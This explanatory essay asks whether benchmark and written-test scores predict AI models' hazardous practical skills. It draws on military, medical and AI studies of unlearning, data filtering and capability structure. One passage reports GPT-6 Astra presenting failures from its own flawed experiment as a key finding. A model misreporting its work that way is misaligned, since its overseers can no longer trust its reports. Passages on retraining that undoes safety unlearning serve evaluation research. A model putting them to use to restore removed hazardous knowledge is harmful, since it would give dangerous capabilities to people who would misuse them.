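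The American armed forces collected some of the best data on whether tests predict real work in the 1980s. A scoring error had let in many recruits with low aptitude, and Congress wanted proof that the entrance test predicted job performance. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes how the services had people do tasks from their own jobs, such as changing a tyre or dismantling a mine, while examiners scored each step. These hands-on tests were so expensive that the services also looked for cheaper substitutes, including written tests of job knowledge. AI evaluators now have nearly the same problem of finding cheaper substitutes for hands-on tests.

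The correlations between written and hands-on scores ranged from 0.35 for vehicle mechanics to 0.61 for machine gunners in the Marine Corps, and averaged 0.47. The correlation for Army medics was 0.46. The Council concluded that written tests are related to hands-on tests but not interchangeable with them.

These figures are somewhat too low, because both tests contain noise. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Reliability measures how consistent a test's scores are, and it is 1 for a test without noise. For one group of Navy machinists, with a correlation of 0.43 and reliabilities of 0.72 and 0.85, the result is

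0.43 / √(0.72 × 0.85) ≈ 0.55

For an evaluator, it makes sense to correct for noise in the hands-on test but not in the written one. The evaluator wants to know about real practical skill but has only the noisy written score to judge it by. Correcting for the hands-on test alone gives 0.51.

The psychologist John Hunter pooled earlier studies and estimated a much higher correlation, as high as 0.80, between job knowledge and hands-on work samples. He corrected for noise and for range restriction, which arises because employers hire only some applicants. The Council warns that these corrections depend on strong assumptions, and the military data illustrate this. Correcting the average of 0.47 for noise, using the machinists' reliabilities, gives about 0.60. Reaching 0.80 would require assuming that service members' written scores vary only 56 percent as much as those of unselected people.

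The Air Force tried a substitute for hands-on tests that is closer to a language model's position. Interviewers asked airmen to explain how they would carry out a task, in some cases with the equipment at hand. Their answers correlated with hands-on scores at 0.54 for jet engine mechanics, 0.57 for avionics specialists and 0.81 for air traffic controllers. Controllers do much of their work by talking and deciding, so it isn't surprising that explaining the work well is a good sign of skill. Virology perhaps involves more decisions than engine repair, but it involves far more handling of materials than air traffic control.

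The correlations are lower in medicine. *Preparedness and performance in pediatric assessment* (Lemoine, Sabourdin and colleagues, 2026) compared written and practical paediatrics exams for 837 students in Paris. The rank correlation was 0.29 in one year's class and 0.21 in the next. Of the students in the top third on the written exam, 45 percent were also in the top third on the practical exam, compared with about 34 percent expected by chance. *Comparability of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs) and Written Tests* (Chang, Holbrook and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies of the two kinds of exam and found that 31 of 40 correlations between total scores were below 0.40.

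The table below shows what these figures imply for a person at the 95th percentile on a written test, which is about where o3 stood among virologists. It assumes both skills follow a bell curve.

| Evidence | Correlation | Best guess for practical skill | Chance of being below average in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter's highest estimate | 0.80 | 91st percentile | 1% |
| Military jobs, average | 0.47 | 78th percentile | 19% |
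| Paris students, first class | 0.29 | 68th percentile | 31% |
| Paris students, second class | 0.21 | 64th percentile | 36% |

The Paris figures probably understate how well written tests predict practical skill. The practical exam had only two eight-minute stations, and up to 60 percent of the marks were for general qualities such as communication. A short practical exam does not even predict another practical exam very well. In *Factors predicting students' performance in the final pediatrics OSCE*, students' final practical scores correlated almost as strongly with their final written scores (0.45) as with their earlier practical scores (0.51).

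Longer-term records give further support to written tests. *The Academic Backbone* includes a factor analysis of five years of written and practical marks at one medical school. A single large factor accounted for about 60 percent of the variance. A possible second factor separated the early years from the clinical years, rather than written work from practical work. Chang and colleagues also describe a study in which low scores on a written licensing exam predicted poor care in later practice. Adding the practical exam did not significantly improve the prediction.

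In people, knowledge and practical skill probably correlate at about 0.5 or 0.6 when examiners measure both well. That is much stronger than the typical correlation of 0.29 between two mental tests, and employers are right to use it. But it still leaves 64 to 75 percent of the variance in practical skill unexplained.

### Hands, practice and ordinary competence

The people in these studies had all practised the work. The military tested service members with at least six months in the job, according to the National Research Council, and the Paris students had been on hospital placements. Among such people, those who know more tend to perform better. A language model is roughly like someone who has read everything about the work but never done it. Nobody like that was in the samples, so the correlation is no evidence of how well such a person would perform.

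Marine riflemen's scores on a general technical aptitude test correlated at 0.51 with land navigation, but only 0.13 with live rifle fire and 0.02 with throwing hand grenades, which depend more on physical skill. If some steps in laboratory work resemble shooting more than map reading, a written score will predict performance on them poorly.

The virologists' own average supports the same conclusion. They got more than three quarters of the VCT questions wrong, in their own specialities and with internet access, yet they presumably do their jobs well enough. They must rely on other things, such as colleagues, repeated attempts, manual skill or time to look things up properly, and a model doesn't gain these by knowing more of the answers.

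Perhaps the most serious gap is in ordinary competence, which examiners take for granted in a professional. Anthropic had experts in biology and chemistry work with an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual safeguards. They found errors of a factor of ten or more, and guessed figures for yields and doses. The model also dismissed real obstacles until someone challenged it. These faults may be worse in that version than in the released one. But we would not expect them from a person who had outscored every virologist on a test of practical knowledge, and an evaluator who interpreted the model's score as if it were a person's would have missed them.

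### When the model only gives advice

Supporters of the human reading can reply that a model doesn't need hands to advise someone who has them, just as a retired surgeon with a tremor can still teach surgery. In their view, the target skill is giving good advice, and a written troubleshooting test measures that much better than it measures laboratory work. The military interviews partly support this view, since airmen who could explain a task well were usually better at it.

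A planning exercise also supports this case. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Some specialised in plant disease and others were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With a model's help, the generalists made up for most of the specialist knowledge they lacked.

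But all five biologists had doctorates, and they produced a written plan rather than a laboratory result. The reply works for them because they already had most of what the model lacks, although applying it to a less experienced user requires several assumptions.

One assumption is that the user can carry out the advice. Suppose the model's advice on some step is right 95 percent of the time, and the user can carry out correct advice 60 percent of the time. If only correct advice works, the step succeeds 57 percent of the time. A perfect model would raise that to 60 percent, while a user who could carry out correct advice 90 percent of the time would raise it to about 86 percent. Past a certain point, a higher VCT score makes little difference because the user's skill limits the success rate.

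The user must also know what to tell the model. A VCT question already contains the relevant observations, because a virologist selected them. A beginner whose cells have died may not notice the detail that explains why, or may report details that don't matter. Staff with scientific training but no expertise in weapons told Anthropic they had to use their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that got useful information.

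Finally, the user has to recognise bad advice. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Three SecureBio biologists who spent about 22 hours in conversation with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 similarly thought its answers would probably do little for novices, partly because the model withheld practical detail, but might help experienced people.

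A high VCT score is therefore most worrying when the user has worked in a biology laboratory and lacks only the virology. It is much weaker evidence about a beginner, and only laboratory trials with novices can measure how much weaker. The reply also holds only if a model that can pick the right answers to a finished question can also guide someone through weeks of confused, half-described problems. A developer may have trained a model for the first task and not the second.

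## The case that each skill depends on its own training

A developer that wants a better coding model collects coding problems, builds practice environments and pays people to check solutions. On the "contingent" view, models become good at any skill mainly through this kind of work. A hazardous skill can then exceed a model's general level because the training happened to cover it, or fall below that level because the training didn't, so an evaluator has to test the skill itself.

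### Two worlds with the same benchmark scores

In November 2025, Epoch AI contrasted a "deep" world with a "contingent" one. In the deep world, developers can only raise one underlying ability, which makes a model better at everything. In the contingent world, developers must do completely unrelated work to improve each skill, and they improve many skills at once because customers want models that can do many things.

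AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word in loosely selected web text, yet they overtook specialised systems at many language tasks.

Ordinary benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, and an invented example shows why. Suppose mathematics and coding have nothing in common in models. A model's score in each subject is the sum of its developer's overall budget, which raises both scores equally, and the extra emphasis the developer puts on that subject. If emphasis varies equally in the two subjects and independently of everything else, the correlation between the scores is

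variance of budgets / (variance of budgets + variance of emphasis)

If the variance of budgets is three times that of emphasis, the correlation between two skills is 0.75. Epoch AI's median correlation for real pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, so skills that each depend on their own training could easily produce the correlations that make a single ability look plausible. Budgets would vary that much, if only because newer models tend to cost more than older ones.

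A skill that no customer pays for improves along with the others in the deep world but not in the contingent world, however well mathematics predicts coding. Few customers ask for help with dangerous viruses, so in the contingent world that skill might not improve. But many ask for secure code, and a model that learns to find and fix weaknesses has learned much of what an attacker needs.

Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. This is hard because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

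### Epoch AI's second component

If developers' priorities matter, they should leave some trace in the scores. Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component held about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as a general factor should. The second had weights in both directions:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
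|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest level of a mathematics benchmark | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will fall | −0.28 |
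| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

A model that scores high on this component is better at long computer tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Epoch AI attributes this to Anthropic's concentration on coding agents, and says that its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without a separate investment.

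The statistical support is weak. The second component was borderline significant in parallel analysis. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models. Models from one developer often resemble each other, so this step may have made the family pattern look clearer than it was. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and a developer can change its priorities within a year.

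Epoch AI treats the component as only "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data a stronger sign, though that spending would also make sense if practice in one industry improved a model's work in others. To find out how far skills depend on their own training, researchers have to change the training for one skill and measure the effect on the others.

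### Making a trained model forget

Unlearning requires the least training of any experiment of this kind. Researchers train a finished model a little further so that it loses one body of knowledge. If a single ability produced all of a model's scores, researchers could hardly lower one score without lowering the others.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing hazardous information, they asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Their unlearning method works on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The method pushes the activations in a direction that disrupts them when the text is hazardous, and keeps the model close to its original state when the text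 is harmless.

Scores on the hazardous questions fell significantly, while scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, stayed mostly the same. Li and colleagues tried and failed to recover the lost knowledge with adversarial prompts and by reading it from the model's activations.

Further training recovers the suppressed knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of retraining or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. They also tested circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. The suppressed knowledge quickly came back when they retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with biological threats.

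A model can't learn virology from unrelated encyclopedia articles, so the knowledge must have been in the network all along. Unlearning is therefore weaker evidence for the contingent view than it first appears. It shows that researchers can block one kind of answer without much damage to the rest, but not that the model ever lacked the skill.

### Leaving a subject out of training

A better experiment trains a model from scratch without the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list. This removed about 8 percent of the main training text and 9 percent of the text for the final phase. They also trained a comparison model of the same design on the unfiltered text.

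O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with the biology questions from WMDP. The unfiltered model reached only about 50 percent on the public version, where always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent. They therefore also used a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no apparent loss on common sense, reading or the non-biological subjects in MMLU.

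Retraining the filtered models on Wikipedia did not restore the removed knowledge. The models also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text, over ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. But that is only about one part in 1,800 of the 550 billion tokens in the original training, so a determined developer could presumably teach the subject again.

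Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, asked whether larger models overcome such gaps. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They hid individual medical words and phrases rather than dropping whole documents. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The largest filtered models did slightly worse than unfiltered ones in biology, the closest neighbouring subject, and no worse in other sciences or the humanities.

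Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtered models still improved at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered models. Some of that improvement probably came from neighbouring subjects, and some from medical text that the filter missed. If general ability could make up for missing training, we would expect the gap to shrink with size, because larger models would work out more medicine from their biology and chemistry.

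Rathi and Radford also compared how much retraining models needed to match the unfiltered model. A model that had unlearned medicine needed one thirteenth as many tokens as one that had never seen the medical tokens. *DETER* (2026) uses filtering as its main baseline and investigates whether the excluded text can instead make a model harder to retrain.

Other researchers confine a subject to one part of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that assigns biology its own set of parameters during training on Wikipedia and sets them to zero afterwards. For any given level of performance on other subjects, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering did. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) does something similar for several broad subjects, including virology, and roughly matches filtering across model sizes. The clean separation comes partly from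 the design of these models, since Rathi and Radford note that ordinary models are not well suited to having a capability removed after training.

These experiments are the best evidence for the contingent view. They show that a model can perform normally in most subjects but have almost no knowledge of one, which a general score would hardly reveal. However, the models are small by current standards, and most of the tests measure factual knowledge. None of the experiments filtered out training text for a skill like hacking, which consists largely of reading and writing code. A filter strict enough to prevent a model from learning to hack might also have to remove much of the programming text.

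### Raising one skill alone

The opposite experiment would be to train a general language model heavily on one hazardous skill and find that no other skill improved. The retraining attacks come close, since they train a model on text about one subject to raise its knowledge of that subject. But Rathi and Radford measured only how well their retrained models predicted medical text, so other skills may have improved too.

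Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences rather than language, is another partial case. Its developers left viruses that infect humans and related organisms out of the training data. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, other researchers later trained the model further on excluded viral data, and it gained a modest ability to recognise coronavirus variants that evade immunity. The model's general ability presumably changed little, but a small amount of specialised data was enough to produce some of the missing skill. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so it is unclear how much of the skill came back.

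A developer might therefore give a model a dangerous skill without noticeably changing its general score. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from filtering, because Evo 2 is a narrow model and the gain was modest.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Specialised training could also make models with the same general score differ at practical work. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders check each result against the requirements they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100 percent means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

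In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent each. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

Three weeks later, Epoch AI published results for newer versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two with the highest ECI. ECI ranks models against one another, so a top rank does not mean that a model's work is good enough to use.

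Nor does the index fix how well a model will do at such work, even if one ability explains most of the differences among models. Suppose that scores on this kind of work have a spread of 20 points across models and that the ECI predicts them with an R² of 0.81, the better of the averages that Ho and colleagues reported for their fit. The typical error for one model is then

20 × √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 8.7 points

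and for the difference between two models it is √2 times as large, or about 12 points. Two models with identical index scores would differ by 20 points or more about one time in ten. Hand grading of a limited set of tasks adds noise of its own. A gap of that size between two models would therefore be weak evidence about which world we live in, but an evaluator should allow for it. If a skill became dangerous at 75 percent, one model could score 65 and the other 85 with the same index score.

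A high overall score can also hide poor performance in one field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including biology and cybersecurity, despite its poor results in software engineering.

### What broad training provides anyway

Defenders of the general-ability view can accept these experiments and still argue that they describe exceptions. O'Brien and colleagues had to search hundreds of millions of documents to keep one subject out of their models. Without that effort, models learn the subject along with everything else. Rathi and Radford write that large-scale pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that later training mostly makes them usable. Models get some training even in hazardous skills that no developer aimed for, because the internet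 contains text about them.

A model may not need much text to learn a skill. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. A developer who has never trained a model for some skill therefore can't assume that the model lacks it.

The filtered models were also more capable than their scores suggest. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when they had the abstracts. They lacked the facts but could still use them when provided, an ability that came from the rest of their training. A low closed-book score therefore overstates how much a gap in knowledge would hinder a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person could use the same search tool without the model,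 so the uplift may be limited when the information is that easy to find.

The second component is too weak to make the first useless. In the models Epoch AI analysed, a model's general level was far more informative than whether it was a Claude model. As long as developers train models on roughly the same broad text and then on roughly the same skills, a general score will remain a sensible first estimate for a skill that nobody has singled out.

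That condition is hard for outsiders to check. O'Brien and colleagues observe that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful text, but none has given precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked. Developers' practice environments for specialised skills are also unknown. An evaluator who estimates a hazardous skill from the general score needs to know about both, because filtering can make the actual skill lower than the estimate and specialised practice can make it higher.

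## Do model scores group the way human abilities do?

To predict a skill better than a general score does, an evaluator needs a proxy test that draws on a narrower ability the skill also requires. For people, Carroll's hierarchy shows which tests share such abilities, so an employer who cares about reasoning can pick almost any good reasoning test. If models' scores fall into the same groups, an evaluator can use the human hierarchy to find the safe test most closely related to a hazardous skill. Otherwise, a test that looks closely related to the skill may predict it no better than an unrelated one.

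### Early attempts to find the groups

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues were the first to test whether model scores group the way human abilities do, using 29 models and 27 tasks from the public benchmark HELM. Burnell labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to require. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.56 and were generally strongest when the tasks shared a label. Factor analysis gave three factors that together accounted for 82 percent of the variance. The team interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). The factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, in a similar way to broad human abilities.

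Some tasks did not group as a psychologist would expect. Two deductive reasoning tasks loaded only weakly on the reasoning factor, while a task of recognising toxic comments, which Burnell had labelled as comprehension, loaded 0.83 on it. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of one OpenAI model, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on it, while the next best model scored 1.0. Those two versions contribute almost four fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly describes how they differ from the other 27 models.

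The three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical standards, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. A Bayesian method that copes better with small samples gave nearly the same groups. They also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with higher reasoning scores (0.44) and lower language modelling scores (−0.50). One stage of training may therefore raise one group of skills and lower another.

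Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They chose twelve tests to represent four abilities from the hierarchy of human abilities, three each for fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and knowledge of particular subjects.

Models' scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. For people, Ilić and Gignac put the usual figure at 0.45 to 0.50, while Carroll's survey gives 0.29. Models' scores are more closely related than people's on either figure, partly because models take very long tests, whose scores contain little noise. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

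However, the human grouping failed. When they fitted four abilities under one general factor, the solution contained negative variances, which are impossible. Their correlation table may explain why. They classed HellaSwag, a test of common sense, as fluid reasoning, but it correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests and at 0.95 with Winogrande, which they classed as reading. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, one classed as reasoning and the other as mathematical knowledge.

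A different structure fitted acceptably, with a general factor that explained 65.6 percent of the variance and a weaker factor shared by the reading and knowledge tests. Ilić and Gignac chose this structure after seeing the data, and had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained, so it needs confirmation in other language models. The weaker factor has a parallel in humans. They cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which reading and subject knowledge correlated at 0.91 after correction for measurement error.

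They call the general factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement. An intelligence test is supposed to use problems the test taker has not practised, while an achievement test, such as a school exam, measures what someone has already learned. They recall the psychologist Douglas Detterman's response to Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Because IBM had built Watson for that quiz, Detterman proposed testing computers on a new set of intelligence tests, without letting their makers add data or programs for the purpose. Language models are trained on so much text that nobody can be sure which problems are new to them.

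If the factor is achievement, that favours the contingent view, because a high general score would then reflect what developers have taught.

Researchers disagree on how many groups model scores form. Haznitrama and colleagues needed only one factor for their 156 models, whereas *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports a finer set of skill dimensions that does not start from human categories. Models' scores on similar tests can be strongly correlated. In Kearns's leaderboard data, two tasks that involve recalling details from a list had a rank correlation of 0.93, while the correlation between a task about sports and a puzzle about liars was 0.11. It is still unclear whether the tests that psychologists group together are also the ones that are similar for a model.

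Some model scores correlate negatively with each other. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests correlated at 0.89 with each other. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that sound harmful. A model that refuses readily does well on the harmful requests and badly on the harmless ones.

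Such tests measure what a model is willing to do more than what it can do, so they don't count against a general ability. But they do show a risk in testing hazardous skills, where a refusal can look like a lack of ability. *AwarenessBench* (2026) also found some negative correlations, with values between cognitive functions ranging from −0.70 to 0.91. It suggests that developers may have put less emphasis on the functions that correlated negatively with the rest.

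### Thirteen psychological tasks

None of these studies directly compared models with people on the same tasks. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, text versions of 13 psychology laboratory tasks from five areas of research. They compared the results with published data from people.

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Repeating digits (digit span); noticing that a letter matches one two or three steps back (n-back); remembering letters while checking sums (operation span) |
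| Cognitive control | Naming a colour despite a conflicting word (Stroop); judging the middle symbol in a row (flanker); responding to one signal but not another (go/no-go) |
| Episodic memory | Learning a word list; telling studied words from related ones; remembering who said what |
| Social reasoning | Answering questions about a character with a false belief; following what people think about other people's thoughts |
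| Metacognition | Rating confidence in an answer; betting on an answer |

To measure how far tasks from the same area belong together, Hou and colleagues subtract one average from another:

grouping = mean correlation within areas − mean correlation between areas

A value of zero means that tasks from the same area are no more closely related than tasks from different areas. A strong general factor that raised every correlation equally would not change the result, so the measure shows whether the areas add anything beyond that factor. The same calculation for Ilić and Gignac's table gives about 0.06, because their tests correlated on average at 0.78 within the four human categories and 0.72 between them. However, their three fluid reasoning tests correlated at only 0.55 with one another.

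No sample of people had done all 13 tasks, but 345 people had done five of them: digit span and n-back from working memory, and the three control tasks. These five tasks make ten pairs, four within an area and six between areas. Grouping was 0.158 in people and −0.022 in models, a difference of 0.180 (95 percent interval −0.102 to 0.371). The estimate is imprecise because the models come from only 23 families, and models in the same family tend to resemble each other. The interval includes zero, so the data do not rule out that these tasks group the same way in models as in people.

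Individual pairs of tasks differ more between people and models. Digit span and n-back, the two working-memory tasks, correlated at 0.317 in people and 0.076 in models. Noise does not explain the models' low figure, because their scores were very consistent. Digit span and Stroop, which come from different areas, correlated at 0.44 in models but only 0.06 in another sample of people. Hou and colleagues checked this pair and five others in two further human samples. Five of the six pairs correlated more strongly in models, though only the difference for digit span and Stroop was statistically reliable.

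The following table uses these correlations to predict the scores of a test taker who is two standard deviations above average on digit span. Each prediction is the digit span score multiplied by the correlation.

| Task to predict | Best guess from human correlation | Best guess from model correlation |
|---|---|---|
| n-back (same area as digit span) | 0.63 above average | 0.15 above average |
| Stroop (different area) | 0.12 above average | 0.88 above average |

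An evaluator who relied on the human correlations would use digit span to predict these models' n-back scores and ignore it when predicting their Stroop scores, and both choices would be mistakes.

Human scores don't always group by the named categories either. Another comparison used 409 people who had done operation span and two episodic memory tasks. Under the original scoring of one episodic task, the two episodic tasks were less closely related to each other than to operation span. Under a different scoring of that task, people showed much stronger grouping than models. Psychologists designed many of these tasks to produce an effect in nearly everyone, and such tasks often measure differences between individuals poorly.

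### 600,600 ways to sort the tasks

An evaluator cares mainly about whether the groups improve predictions. Hou and colleagues left out one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task from a general dimension based on the other twelve. Adding the family's average on the other tasks from the same area reduced the error by 3 percent, with an interval from −5.9 to 6.0 percent, so it may not have helped.

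They also checked whether arbitrary groups would predict scores as well as the psychological areas did. They tried all 600,600 ways to sort the 13 tasks into three groups of three and two groups of two, and 14.62 percent of these groupings did at least as well. Researchers usually want that share to be below 5 percent before they conclude that a grouping beats chance.

To check whether the test was too weak to detect human-like groups, Hou and colleagues simulated sets of scores with a grouping of about 0.16, the strength in the 345 people. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5 percent of arbitrary groupings matched the true one. The test would therefore probably have detected groups that strong across all 13 tasks in models. This is better evidence against human-like groups than the comparison on five tasks, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody knows whether people's scores on all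 13 tasks would group that strongly.

Sorting the tasks by the form of the answer or by the correlations in the other model families gave no reliable improvement, so the study offers no better grouping to replace the human one. It did find a broad shared dimension that accounted for 39 percent of the variance, which is close to the figure for people and far below the 75 percent that Haznitrama and colleagues found on ten popular benchmarks. The lower figure fits the suspicion that popular benchmarks overstate how far a general score extends to other skills.

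The models were also small, ranging from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, and only nine had 27 billion or more. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results may not hold for the leading ones. Some differences between models and people are smaller in larger models. In the Stroop task, a conflicting word raised models' error rate by 37 percentage points and people's by 5, but the increase for the nine largest models was only about 4 points more than people's. Models also gave more false alarms than people in the n-back task, and that difference did not shrink in larger models. The way scores group could also change with model size.

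No people took the text versions of the tests, so some of the differences may come from the rewriting. For example, the word list stayed in the models' input throughout the list-learning task. Models recalled 13.5 of the 16 words on the first trial and then did not improve, while people recalled 7.2 and gained about 1.5 words per trial. For a model this is largely a copying task, so there is little reason to expect its scores to correlate with the same things as scores on a memory test.

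### How a test can change its meaning

A test may also group with different tests in a model than in people because the model solves it differently. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model false-belief stories, in which a character is mistaken about the facts, and examined the model's inner workings. Some of its attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, tracked the mismatch between the belief and the facts.

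The same pattern appeared when the mismatch involved an inaccurate photograph instead of a belief, and in tasks without natural language. Psychologists classify false-belief stories as tests of social reasoning, but for this model they may belong with tests of keeping track of outdated information, such as the old value of a variable in a program. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs. A shared mechanism also does not prove that scores on the two kinds of test correlate across models.

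A model can also have one skill but lack another that people learn along with it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that tests of social reasoning borrowed from psychology assume that whoever takes them reasons consistently about a situation, which current models do not always do. Most of these tests check whether a model can predict what someone will do. A model can do this well and still fail to adapt to a partner who behaves in a very simple way. Guiding a beginner through laboratory work requires the ability to adapt.

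### The order of difficulty

When we infer what people can do, we rely on which problems are harder as well as on which abilities tend to go together. Examiners set hard problems and assume that people who solve them can also solve easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on easy problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 sets, each with an original and three close variants.

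The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a set of four questions as passed only if a model answered each question correctly on all four tries. The same five models passed 86 percent of the sets on average.

The results also show what kind of failure this is. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8 percent chance of answering a question correctly four times in a row. If its failures came from missing abilities, it would fail all four questions in a set together, and it would complete about 94 percent of the sets. If each failure had nothing to do with the others, it would complete

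0.938⁴ ≈ 77 percent

The actual figure was 80.5 percent, much closer to what we would expect if failures were unrelated. Once an evaluator knows a model's average score, the model's success on one question adds little information about whether it will succeed on a close variant.

We can't conclude that people are more consistent than models, because Kelly and colleagues gave people only the original questions, with one try at each. People were right 90.8 percent of the time on the questions that made it into the final test. If their errors were unrelated, a person would get all four questions in a set right about 68 percent of the time.

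But people and models make mistakes on different kinds of tasks. People were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76 percent) and most accurate on vision (84 percent). Models scored 98 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks but 83 percent on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest categories for people.

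The negative correlation applies to these questions and not to easy tasks in general, because they were chosen as questions that people find simple and that at least one model had failed. The human and model figures also come from somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The result still shows that an examiner cannot assume that models follow the human order. Misread images caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and the most common errors were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting. A model that has mastered the theory of biology may still miscount the colonies in a photograph of a culture dish, a task that students can do long before they master the theory.

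### Choosing a proxy and reading its score

An evaluator might want to predict how well models find weaknesses in software, using either a test of logical puzzles or a test of repairing programs. A psychologist might favour the puzzles as a purer measure of reasoning. If models have scores on all three tasks, the evaluator can check which test better predicts held-out scores on the target, and whether either predicts them better than a general score alone. If no model has a score on the target, the general score is the safer starting point, and the evaluator should not narrow the margin of error just because one test seems closely related to the target by human standards.

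The evaluator also has to decide whether occasional success is enough to cause harm. Suppose a model succeeds at some step half the time, and its attempts are independent. An attacker who can try four times and recognise success will get through

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94 percent

of the time. Someone who needs four such steps to work in succession, with no chance to repeat any, will succeed 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, of the time. Many computer attacks resemble the case with retries, at least until a defender notices. Laboratory work is often closer to the case without them, because a failed culture can cost weeks.

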